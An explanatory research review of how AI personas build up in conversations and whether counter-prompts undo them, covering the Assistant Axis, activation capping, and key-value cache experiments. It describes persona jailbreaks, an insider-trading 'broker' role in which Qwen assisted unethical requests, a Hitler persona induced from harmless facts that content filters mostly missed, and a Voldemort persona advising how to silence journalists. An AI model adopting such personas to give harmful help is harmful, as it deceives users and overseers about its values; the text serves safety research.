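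If the residual shift shrank to 0.5, an explanation would have a projection of 9.5, inside the Assistant range. But if Qwen's explanations of this kind ran only from 9.8 to 10.2 in conversations that never mentioned the broker, 9.5 would still be a residual shift. The Assistant range covers many subjects, so it may be too wide to reveal a small shift. A larger shift could also lie off the axis, as in the state (10, 6).

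There may also have been nothing wrong with the explanations, on the axis or off it. The broker instruction may have had little effect while the user asked about research for a hobby trader, then regained its effect when the user asked for something illegal. The regression makes this quite plausible, because if one message can bring the projection back to the Assistant range, the next can move it out again.

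To separate a reset from a carry-over, researchers need the same current message after different histories. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses such a design to study behaviour. In one set of conversations the disclosures deepen over seven turns and then return to a shallow level, while in a matched set they stay shallow throughout. At each later turn t, the study compares behaviour after the two histories and calculates a retention ratio:

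retention at turn t = difference at turn t / difference at turn 7

The same ratio would work for projections. Suppose that at the end of the unethical requests, Qwen's projection were 5 lower than in a matched conversation without the broker, and that three turns later, on an identical question about portfolio research, it were 1 lower. The retention would be 1/5, or 0.2. A full reset would give 0. If the projection only looked normal because the subject had changed, the retention would be well above 0. The broker conversation has no matched conversation to compare it with, so we don't know how much of the recovery was a change in Qwen's state and how much was a change of subject.

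### Holding the projection in range

The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether the position on the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which raises any projection below a chosen value τ to τ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls such a rule a floor and reserves "cap" for an upper limit, which is clearer.

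Lu and colleagues chose τ by looking at 912,000 earlier replies, and the best value was close to the projection of an average default-Assistant reply. The rule had a useful effect only when they applied it at several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings applied it at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. It reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent. Both figures are large, and the benchmark scores make it unlikely that capping worked merely by damaging the models' general abilities.

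This is good evidence that something along the axis influences whether a model goes along with a harmful persona. It is less clear how specific the effect is to this direction. When Lu and colleagues instead capped the projection along the first principal component, which is quite similar to the axis, harmful replies fell by less, which suggests that the exact direction matters. But a direction can have an effect just because it lies close to another one, so Danilov and colleagues included a control matched for geometry when they steered a model and measured its movement along a similar axis. Capping along directions matched in this way would be a stricter test of the Assistant Axis.

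Much of the harm also remained with capping. Without it, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Even a 60 percent reduction would leave about 26 to 35 percent, many times the rate for the same kind of question with no jailbreak. Harmful replies have therefore occurred with a projection near normal in two cases, first after ordinary questions brought it there and now after the researchers forced it there.

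The capped conversation described earlier, in which Qwen kept its criminal role but gave no harmful information, was a replay of this one with the same user messages. In the original, Qwen refused the passport request only half the time. One difference is that capping was active from the first turn. When the user asked about the passport, the original transcript already included several replies in which Qwen had helped with unethical requests, and the capped transcript had none. Those replies may explain much of the harm that remained in the original conversation. Switching capping on only at the passport question, without changing the earlier transcript, would test this.

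The replay also shows how closely the reading follows the text. Lu and colleagues took the readings in these conversations at the middle layer, around layer 32 in Qwen, but the capping began at layer 46. A change at layer 46 can't affect layer 32 for the same token, and later tokens at layer 32 attend only to keys and values computed at that layer. Capping can therefore affect those readings only through the words the model goes on to write. If the readings in the capped run also came from the middle layer, then the projection stayed in the Assistant range because Qwen wrote more like the Assistant. The recovery in the original conversation could have happened the same way.

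### Three models and one straight line

These results come from three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. All three are dense models, which use all their weights for every token, unlike mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some. Only Qwen was trained to reason at length before answering, and the researchers switched off its thinking mode. Lu and colleagues note that none was a frontier model even at the time. A model that reasons first might restate the broker instruction before it answers the passport question, or state that the instruction no longer applies. In either case, researchers could take readings at many more tokens.

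Most of the users were simulated. People read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, and the drift appeared whichever of the three models played the user. Real users may change the subject more often, which would lower the correlation between consecutive messages. The regression figures partly depend on that correlation.

Lu and colleagues also think the assumption of a linear axis is probably flawed. Models may represent some information about the Assistant nonlinearly, and some may be in the weights without showing up explicitly in the activations, so a projection would miss both kinds.

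A model may not have a single Assistant Axis. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the axes for about 30 languages. The Chinese axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one. Its similarity to the other non-English axes averages 0.51, while those axes average 0.79 among themselves. Yet the default Assistant projects closer to the Assistant end of the English axis in Chinese than in any other non-English language. If the user had switched to Chinese halfway through the insider-trading conversation, a normal reading on the English axis would have been weak evidence that the broker persona was gone.

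## Personas built from facts in the context: how much contrary evidence undoes them

Qwen took on the persona of an information broker because a single message told it to. It's hard to say how strong such an instruction is, and so how strong a counter-prompt must be to cancel it. But a model can also pick up a persona from a series of small facts that aren't labeled as a role. Researchers can count those facts, then add contrary ones and see how many it takes to return the model to baseline.

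Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life in its context. None of the answers, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border", was harmful or identified him on its own. They then asked the model one of five biographical questions, such as its name, or one of five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model checked whether the biographical answers matched Hitler and scored the open ones from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how well they fit the values developers intend.

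After about six facts about Hitler, half of the answers to biographical questions were his. The alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, even though the facts covered topics such as his favourite music and daily habits. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, because the post also reports an alignment of only 20 to 30 percent for Llama with 32 facts, while on a broader set of 38 questions the score fell only from about 91 to about 74.

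Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. Half of the answers about identity matched the persona after 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted the harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but expressed the harmful personas' views on unrelated questions up to 80 percent of the time. Earlier, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues produced broad misalignment from narrow examples in the context, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. Kim and colleagues say such examples demonstrate the bad behaviour itself, whereas their own facts do not. Content filters flagged 3 percent of the contexts containing these facts, compared with 24 to 33 percent of direct instructions to adopt the same personas.

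Facts in the context produce a persona only if they point to a particular person. In Berczi and colleagues' tests, up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no persona.

It's also unclear how fully the model adopts these personas. A reader who put the facts into a single message found that Llama discussed the profile as if it belonged to someone else. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen similar behaviour, and that personas induced this way are "largely role-play". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives this some support. According to Beckmann and Butlin, it found that role-play leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact. If the model has just guessed that the user wants an impression of Hitler, a request to stop might work quite well.

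### Adding up the evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how such personas build up. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in the persona, which each new example raises. The odds are the probability of the persona divided by the probability of its absence, and the formula gives their logarithm:

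log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, which is well below zero for a persona that a chat model rarely adopts. N is the number of examples, γ is the weight given to them, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each additional example count for less. In the steering term, m is the strength of the steering vector and a is its effect per unit of strength. The probability of an in-character answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). This curve is S-shaped, so the first few examples seem to do little and the next few change the model's behaviour abruptly.

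Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They put up to 128 yes-or-no answers in character in the context and steered the model at various strengths. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. Three other models gave similar results. The formula failed under very strong steering, which pushed the answers toward chance, and it fits averages better than individual answers. Still, the fit is good for a formula with four parameters. Berczi and colleagues found that it also described the results for the Hitler facts well.

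The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −5, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, and no steering, N* = (5/2)² = 6.25, which is close to the six facts that Llama needed. After 16 facts, the log-odds are −5 + 2 × 4 = 3, so the model would answer in character 95 percent of the time.

To bring in contrary evidence, we have to go beyond what Bigelow and colleagues tested, because every example in their contexts supported the persona. But their derivation counts the examples that fit the persona and those that don't, so it extends naturally. With K facts for the persona and M against it,

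log-odds = b + γ(K − M) / (K + M)^α

The same invented values, with K = 16, give these results:

| Contrary facts (M) | Log-odds | Chance of an in-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 10 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 16 | −5.0 | 0.7% |

About five contrary facts bring the odds back to even. This is fewer than the six or so that established the persona, because the starting odds strongly favor the Assistant. Returning to baseline, however, takes all 16. After ten, the model answers as the Assistant 93 percent of the time, but the log-odds of the persona are still 2.4 higher than at the start. So even under this simple formula, a model can produce normal-looking text while some of the persona remains.

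In the formula, a remainder of 2.4 has the same effect as steering toward the persona with strength 2.4/a. The remainder might not show up in a projection, though, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's answers, not its activations.

### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis if it takes more to get it out of a state than it took to get it in. The formula predicts no hysteresis because it depends only on the number of facts on each side, not on their order, so 16 Hitler facts followed by 5 contrary ones should have the same effect as the same 21 facts shuffled.

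Researchers could test whether an established persona is hard to undo by giving a model the same facts in two orders, with the facts that support the persona either before or after the contrary ones. If the persona is stronger when its supporting facts come first, it is hard to undo. If it is weaker, the model probably just gives more weight to recent text.

In a longer conversation, the model's own answers can add evidence for the persona, and the effect can be mistaken for hysteresis. Suppose that after the 16 facts the model answers six questions as Hitler before anyone adds contrary facts. If each answer in the context counts as much as a fact, K rises to 22, and even odds require about eight contrary facts instead of five. A researcher who counted only the inserted facts would wrongly attribute the increase to hysteresis. The broker's earlier in-character replies may have had the same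 effect.

### What contrary facts did

Berczi and colleagues tested contrary facts, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". When they mixed these into the context, the model shifted to the Hitler persona more slowly, as the formula predicts. This result doesn't show whether such facts can remove a persona that the model has already adopted.

They measured removal in models they had fine-tuned. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the training data) and then put ordinary Assistant answers in the context. After the second epoch, the model identified as Hitler 71 percent of the time, and the Assistant answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment. After the fifth, it identified as Hitler 99 percent of the time, and the answers recovered only 14 percent.

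Beckmann and Butlin cite this post for the claim that a model is hard to steer back once it enters the evil persona during a conversation. The post doesn't support that, because the personas that proved hard to reverse came from training.

The drop from 68 to 14 percent doesn't show hysteresis either. In an earlier draft, Berczi and colleagues write the log-odds as a sum of terms for the model's prior, the fine-tuning and the context. Suppose the contrary answers subtract 3 from the log-odds at both stages. A model at 71 percent then falls to 11 percent, while one at 99 percent falls only to 83 percent. These are rates of identifying as Hitler rather than alignment scores, but they show that adding terms can produce a contrast of this size.

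Another of their results is harder to explain by simple addition. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler only when a question appeared between special markers. Contrary answers between the same markers reduced how often it identified as Hitler from 60 percent to 0, while contrary answers without the markers raised it to 72 percent.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model keeps separate beliefs for marked and unmarked text. That would explain why unmarked evidence doesn't lower the figure, but not obviously why the figure rises from 60 to 72. If each figure rests on 100 replies, as in their main experiments, the rise is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The fall to zero is too large to be chance, so it seems to matter whether contrary evidence comes in the same format as the persona. They also found that markers could switch a persona on and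 off when the persona came from the context alone, so a counter-prompt might fail simply because it looks unlike the text that created the persona.

### One instruction against many turns

A counter-prompt is usually a single instruction rather than a list of facts. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) gives some idea of how strongly an instruction influences a model compared with a contrary pattern of behaviour. Camassa and Shiller told 13 models to behave one way, then inserted up to 50 replies in which the assistant behaved differently. In one pair of conditions, the instruction asked for a casual persona and the replies were formal and academic, or the reverse.

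Across the tasks that called for full replies, which also included translation and coding, models followed the instruction 43 percent of the time on average. The number of contrary turns needed to bring this down to half ranged from 1 for Hermes-4 70B to 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43 for GPT-5.2. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering raised its average from 57 to 92 percent. In these tests the instruction came before the contrary replies. A counter-prompt comes after the persona's replies, and an instruction may be considerably stronger in that position.

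Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, put the instruction last. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a clean conversation:

gap = P(wrong answer after the reset) − P(wrong answer in a clean context)

Because this measure uses probabilities, it can detect a remaining effect even when the model's top answer is correct. The tests covered seven open models on two sets of questions, for 14 pairs of model and question set.

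| Repair | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Reset request, retraction, system message or self-check, with the history kept | 2–3 |
| Neutral summary in place of the history | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the factual task | 12 |
| Removal of the history | 14 |

A pair counted as restored only if all five measures came close to their clean values, so restoring only 2 or 3 of 14 pairs doesn't mean the requests usually had no effect. But some gaps from the clean values were large. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder questions, the wrong answer was still 63 percentage points more likely after a reset than in a clean conversation. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was 27 points on those questions and small on the others.

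The perfect score for removing the history is expected, because the model's input is then almost the same as in the clean conversation. When Shnaidman removed the pressure turns one at a time, behaviour improved steadily but reached baseline only once all of them were gone. This is consistent with each remaining turn still counting as evidence.

Strong evidence can outweigh the earlier history even when that history stays in the context. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place and added trusted evidence about the correct answer, accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent. This is close to a best case, because the evidence came from the benchmark itself.

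Shnaidman calls the remaining gap "sycophancy hysteresis", but it isn't hysteresis in the sense above. Simple addition would predict some remainder, because the model received several turns of pressure and only one request countering them. False answers also differ from personas, because a model that half believes a false claim has more reason to keep giving it than a model knowingly playing a pirate has to continue after the user asks it to stop.

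Personas may fade without a counter-prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found that replies under an assigned persona became more like baseline replies over long dialogues. Ordinary turns may therefore act as contrary evidence, which would also fit the broker's return to the Assistant range on the axis.

### Voldemort's name and Voldemort's advice

A counter-prompt might get the model to use its own name again without restoring its values. *Personascope*, a set of tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, measures identity and values separately. Persona-Adoption Depth measures how fully a model identifies as the persona and keeps doing so under pressure. Value Drift measures how far its behaviour moves toward harm, based mostly on refusals of harmful requests and alignment scores. A judge model scores the replies to 30 test items.

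A model can adopt a persona's identity without adopting its values. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Lord Voldemort both after reading facts about him and after a system prompt told it to be him. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model that had read the facts refused, while the one given the system prompt advised turning the public against them. A model playing Marie Curie also adopted her identity deeply, but its values barely changed.

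Two things may explain why this seems at odds with the large fall in alignment that the Hitler facts caused in Llama. GPT-4.1 was more resistant in that test too, and its alignment fell only to between 70 and 80. Open questions about ruling the world also probably draw out the persona's views more than a direct request for harmful advice does.

One Personascope item begins, "Please step out of any character you may have been playing," and then asks the model who it is. Models with personas built from facts alone generally identified themselves as AIs, which is the best evidence here that a request can end such a persona. However, most configurations had only eight samples per item, and wording mattered a great deal. On a related item that asked fine-tuned models to step out of character, they scored 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one.

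A counter-prompt has to undo whatever the persona changed in the model's identity or values. The Curie persona changes only the identity, while the Voldemort persona in the system prompt changes both. In Voldemort's case the values matter more, because a model that says it is an AI and then explains how to silence journalists has not reverted in any useful sense.

Berczi and colleagues found no configuration with high drift and low adoption, but they measured drift only while the persona was in place. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model that gives up the name when asked to drop the persona also gives up the values. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the journalists again after the counter-prompt.

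## Two experiments on the key-value cache: how a past persona reaches later replies

If a model stops calling itself Voldemort when asked but still offers his advice, something must carry the persona from earlier turns into the new reply. The weights don't change during the conversation, but the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values for earlier tokens, grows with every turn. In two experiments, researchers altered this cache directly to see how doing so affected a persona. Neither experiment included a counter-prompt, but both give some idea of what one has to overcome.

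### What can stay shifted

The cache contains nothing that the same model couldn't recompute from the text, though it is far larger. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) estimates that someone who exchanged 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant would produce about 49 MB of text in a year, and between 0.34 and 3.6 TB of cached keys and values. The paper proposes keeping old caches as long-term memory for personal assistants, but even in its design the text is the authoritative record, and the cache only saves the work of processing it again.

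Chat services already use the cache in this way. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how a server keeps the keys and values of earlier turns in memory or on disk, so it processes only the new tokens on each turn. According to Beckmann and Butlin, when a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript, which introduces only small rounding errors.

The cache can still hold things that the text doesn't state. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Claude writing a rhyme. When it was asked to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the next line, which then ended with that word. The same model would recover this plan if it rebuilt its cache from the text, but a different model that took over halfway through the line would compute its own keys and values and might choose another rhyme.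 Similarly, the activations behind a reply in a pirate persona may contain more than the pirate's words, but for a given model the transcript still determines those activations.

Without steering, a residual shift lasts only as long as the earlier turns stay in the context. A new conversation starts at baseline unless the service adds a summary or other memory of the old one.

It also follows that a counter-prompt can't erase anything. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the pirate's entries in the cache are exactly the same after "stop being a pirate now" as they were before. The counter-prompt can only change how later tokens use them. Each attention head computes a weighted average of the stored values:

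output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The weights a are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the current token's query. Suppose, with invented figures, that each value stored at a pirate token has a component of 8 units along a pirate direction and all other values have none. A head that gives 40 percent of its weight to the pirate tokens adds 3.2 units along that direction. If the counter-prompt reduces that share to 5 percent, the head adds 0.4 units.

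Because attention weights are never exactly zero, a small trace of the persona will almost always remain, but it matters only if it is large enough to have an effect. The trace can also grow again. A question about ships produces different queries from a question about eggs, and may increase the share of attention that goes to the pirate tokens.

### Editing the cache behind an unchanged transcript

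Beckmann and Butlin tested whether a model's replies depend on the keys and values it has cached for the persona's own words. They used Qwen 3 32B and the conversation about AI consciousness from Lu and colleagues' study, in which the model gradually comes to speak as a conscious being. Beckmann and Butlin call this persona Aura.

The researchers had Qwen process the finished conversation, then shifted its cached entries toward the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis by about 15 percent. They edited only layers 32 to 47 of the model's 64, and only the tokens the model had written. They did not change the transcript, including everything Aura had said.

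They then asked "who are you?" ten times with each version of the cache. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original cache and a "language model" all ten times with the edited one. They also asked 12 questions about inner experience, the morality of AI and safety, with ten replies to each. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura), and the average fell from 5.5 with the original cache to 2.1 with the edited one.

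Beckmann and Butlin reason that the edit should have made no difference if Qwen had worked out its persona afresh from other cues in the context. The contrast is too sharp to be chance, though it comes from a single conversation with a single model. So activations stored during a persona's replies seem to influence which character speaks next.

The experiment is less informative about what normally maintains the Aura persona, because the edit added a push toward the Assistant at every token the model had written. That push might outweigh the persona even if the persona depended mostly on something else, such as the user's messages. The paper also gives no result for an equally large edit in a random direction, although it refers readers to an online repository for further baselines. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary.

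We also don't know how close 2.1 is to baseline. If Qwen would score 2 on these questions in a fresh conversation, the edit removed nearly all of Aura. If it would score 0, more than a third of the persona remained, through the words, the user's tokens or the layers that the edit didn't change.

The result gives a mechanism by which a persona's own replies could count as further evidence for it. After a counter-prompt tells the model to stop being a pirate, later tokens can still attend to the cache entries stored at the pirate replies. Editing those entries after the counter-prompt would show how much of any residual shift comes from them.

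### Readings on the user's words

In a companion experiment on the same conversation, Beckmann and Butlin looked at which tokens show the persona. They compared an ordinary run with one that used activation capping to keep the model near the Assistant end while it wrote its replies. They did not cap activations while the model processed the user's messages.

On the model's own tokens, the ordinary run drifted away from the Assistant and the capped run did not, as expected. On the user's tokens, the two runs gave nearly identical readings throughout. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that while the model processes a user's message, it uses the same axis to represent the user instead of its own persona. On this view, the persona isn't active during the user's turn, and the model reconstructs it when it starts writing again, partly from the stored activations of its earlier replies.

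The measurement shows only that one number hardly depends on the persona at those tokens, which isn't enough to establish that explanation, because the persona could be present along other directions. If the capped layers came after the layer that the researchers read, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, capping could have affected these readings only through the words of the earlier replies.

Still, a normal projection on the message "stop being a pirate now" would not be evidence that the model has returned to baseline. The message consists of user tokens, and a projection averaged over them might look the same whether or not the persona is about to return.

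This may be compatible with Anthropic's finding that persona vectors are active before the model writes its first word, because Anthropic measured them at the end of the prompt, not throughout the user's message. The persona could well become active only at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. To test this, researchers would have to report the projection at each token across that boundary.

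### What the cache can carry without the text

In an ordinary conversation, a persona changes both the model's words and its stored activations, so it's hard to tell how much each affects later replies. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separated the two for a simpler property, whether an activation pattern is associated with good or bad feelings.

They had models write short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While a model processed and wrote about one zone, they steered it along a direction built from passages about positive and negative states. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. For each conversation they measured the choice twice, once with the cache kept from the steered run and once with a cache rebuilt from the same text without steering:

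effect of the words = preference with the rebuilt cache

effect of the hidden state = preference with the kept cache − preference with the rebuilt cache

Here the preference is the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name. In OLMo-2-32B, the model Berg and Kaiser studied most closely, both effects grew with steering strength. In a stricter version, they had the model write all the passages without steering, then steered it only while it reprocessed them to build the cache. The hidden effect was about as large as before, and it remained when the replies were empty and the conversation contained little more than the zone's name.

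Random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects, so the result is not a general reaction to a disturbed cache. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment needs the same kind of comparison. Berg and Kaiser found no robust hidden effect in two of their seven models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, the model Beckmann and Butlin used. An effect did appear in Qwen3-32B when Berg and Kaiser asked which zone it would rather avoid. They also steered at one layer, while Beckmann and Butlin edited sixteen, so the weak result for Qwen doesn't refute Beckmann and Butlin's. It does suggest that the strength of this route varies between models and between questions.

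These hidden effects depend on steering. When Berg and Kaiser rebuilt the cache without it, the hidden part necessarily disappeared. If a user had only asked for a pirate persona, the kept and rebuilt caches would match apart from rounding. The experiment therefore shows that stored activations can influence a later choice even when the text contains no sign of them, but it doesn't show that a persona leaves a trace beyond what the transcript determines.

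Such a trace can also be hard to see in the model's answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B toward a concept, such as love or death, while it processed the fixed text of a first turn. They then removed the steering and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. By default, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

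Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a stronger signal in the layers before the output. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64 and was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" could come close to 100 percent after an injection. The last two or three layers then weakened it sharply. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, compared with 0.8 percent without one.

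Part of this may be uncertainty rather than detection, because the injection also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. But the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which general uncertainty would not explain. It identified programming almost every time, but never cats or bread.

Here the model's activations were altered even though its answer was normal, and changing the prompt was enough to reveal the difference. The alteration was a single concept added by steering, so we can't assume that a dropped persona behaves the same way. But a normal reply to one question after a counter-prompt may only mean that the final layers suppressed the persona's effect on that reply.

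### Why a push on one token does not last

The second cache experiment, reported in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026), began with a failed attempt at steering. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a system prompt for Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran. They then tried to turn the nurse into Priya, an anxious, apologetic coding bootcamp graduate, by adding a vector to the activations at layer 24 or 28 of 32 at every token.

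To see whether the push accumulated, they compared its size with the change that followed it:

R = ‖activation at the next token, before its push − activation at this token, after its push‖ / ‖push‖

If R is near 0, the next token starts from where the push left the last one. If R is near 1 and the change is opposite to the push, the push has vanished by the next token. For strong pushes, R was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the change went against the Priya direction at every step.

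Sun and colleagues call this "reset dynamics" and describe the model as exerting a restoring force, but the architecture offers a simpler explanation. Every token starts from its own embedding and passes through the layers anew. A vector added at layer 28 alters the cached keys and values only in later layers, so it can reach the next token's layer 28 only by changing which word the model chooses. The reset therefore requires no restoring force, and it gives little reason to expect a model to return to the default Assistant just as readily once a persona's prompt is withdrawn.

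The figures fit this explanation. If no part of the push carries over, the measured change is the ordinary difference between two neighbouring tokens, n, minus the push, f. When these are roughly perpendicular,

R = √(1 + n²/f²)

Sun and colleagues measured an R of 1.64 with a weak push of 4.0 units, which followed a different rule. That R corresponds to an ordinary difference of about 5.2 units. The same difference would give an R of 1.04 for a push of 17.8 units and 1.01 for one of 35.5, and the measured values were 1.00 and 0.98. So the ratio gives no reason to think that anything pulls the model back toward its previous persona.

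Other steering experiments also found little carry-over. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at one token had a limited effect on the internal state at the next step, and recommends repeating the intervention during generation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests carry-over across layers by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect on the task unless it came late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. Before those blocks, the layers had not converted the added vector into a change that would persist without it.

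Yet *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) finds that brief steering can affect how a model formats its final answer, even when the steering stopped well before and the model has reasoned for a stretch in between. The paper considers two explanations, a lasting hidden state and the words the model wrote in the meantime. Berg and Kaiser's results suggest that both can contribute. In either case, the effect reaches later tokens through the context, and the residual stream does not carry it forward on its own.

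The same must be true of a persona. The model has to recreate it at each token from the context, so nothing has to wear off before a counter-prompt can work. It can work on the next reply if it changes what the model takes from the earlier turns.

### Giving the nurse Priya's cache

Sun and colleagues then changed the cache directly. They recorded the keys and values from a run in which the model played Priya. While the model answered as Nurse Reyes, they overwrote its cache with the recorded keys and values after every step, either at all layers or in one group of layers. The user always asked why a sourdough starter had died.

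The experiments used three main measures. Alignment is the cosine similarity of the stored values to Priya's, minus their cosine similarity to the nurse's. Persona markers are phrases typical of Priya, such as "bootcamp", "um" and "oh no", counted per 100 words. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and it falls when the text becomes repetitive.

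| Layers replaced | Alignment | Priya's markers per 100 words | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| Early (1–8) | 0.91 | none (0.3, or 0 under stricter matching) | 0.85 |
| Middle (9–20) | 0.89 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Late (21–31) | 0.84 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

Replacing the middle layers was the only swap that clearly transferred Priya's manner without much repetition. Replacing the early layers left the nurse's style intact. Replacing all layers produced the most markers of Priya's manner, but it also made the model repeat phrases like "three months, three months, three months". Replacing the late layers transferred markers too, but the text was very repetitive. The paper's results clearly show this late-layer transfer, although its introduction groups the late layers with the early ones as transferring no markers.

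Sun and colleagues correctly conclude that alignment alone doesn't predict behaviour, but the alignment figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The researchers put Priya's stored values into the replaced layers, so the high scores there mostly confirm that the replacement took place. The table does show that the same persona information can matter a great deal in one group of layers and very little in another.

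Sun and colleagues also took a more informative reading at layer 28. They measured the activation's distance from the nurse average and from the Priya average in a space of ten persona dimensions, then subtracted the second distance from the first. A positive value means the activation is closer to Priya. Replacing the middle layers gave +3.83. Those layers end at 20, so the model's own computation had carried the change upward. The full and late replacements gave similar readings, +3.96 and +4.09, but produced much more repetitive text. Quite different kinds of reply can therefore have similar late-layer readings.

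Beckmann and Butlin's edit also reached the middle of the network, covering about 50 to 73 percent of Qwen's depth, while Sun and colleagues' middle group of layers covered 28 to 63 percent of Llama's. When Sun and colleagues divided that group into three, layers 9 to 12 transferred almost no markers on their own, while layers 13 to 16 transferred 5.6 and layers 17 to 20 transferred 6.2. The region just past the midpoint therefore looks like a good place to search for what remains of a persona after a counter-prompt, though two models and two kinds of edit are limited evidence.

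Each condition has only ten samples, with one pair of personas, one question and 50-token replies. The two personas were unusually far apart, at 7.2 units against a typical 3 or so, which makes effects easier to detect than for similar characters. The alignment scores come from a single sample per condition. The markers are also a poor measure of identity, because many of Priya's are hesitations, and a model may also hesitate and repeat itself because its output is breaking down. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have controlled the persona's behaviour.

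In a longer check with three samples of up to 150 tokens, the markers under middle-layer replacement fell from 16.7 to 11.9 per 100 words. In an ordinary run as Priya they fell from 17.5 to 11.7, so the transferred persona faded no faster than a real one. But the researchers were still overwriting the cache at every step, so the check didn't test whether the model would have gone back to being the nurse once they stopped. That question is much closer to what a counter-prompt is supposed to achieve.

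### The same words after different histories

The main comparison has another weakness. Priya's cache includes the keys and values of her own reply, so the model playing the nurse was in effect reading an answer Priya had already begun. It might have picked up her manner from those words alone, as it would from a transcript.

Sun and colleagues therefore ran a same-text control, in which two copies of the model processed the same reply tokens side by side. One copy had the nurse's system prompt and the other had Priya's, but every token after that was identical. At each step, they overwrote the nurse copy's keys and values with those the Priya copy had computed for the same token, and read the activation at layer 28. Because both copies processed the same reply, the imported entries could no longer contain a different one.

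| Layers replaced | Reading at layer 28, main experiment | Reading at layer 28, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| Middle | +3.83 | +3.60 |
| Late | +4.09 | +2.42 |
| All | +3.96 | +2.83 |

Replacing the middle layers left 94 percent of the shift toward Priya, replacing the late layers left 59 percent, and replacing all layers left 71 percent. So the same word has different keys and values depending on which persona the model has been told to play, and these differences are large enough to change later activations. This is the strongest evidence in either experiment that the cache carries information about a persona beyond the wording.

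However, the model produced the shared text during the manipulation, so the text may have included some of Priya's mannerisms, which both copies then processed. Sun and colleagues therefore claim only that imported words don't explain the whole shift. The two system prompts also stayed different throughout, so the control doesn't show whether a persona would survive in the cache after a new instruction replaced the old one.

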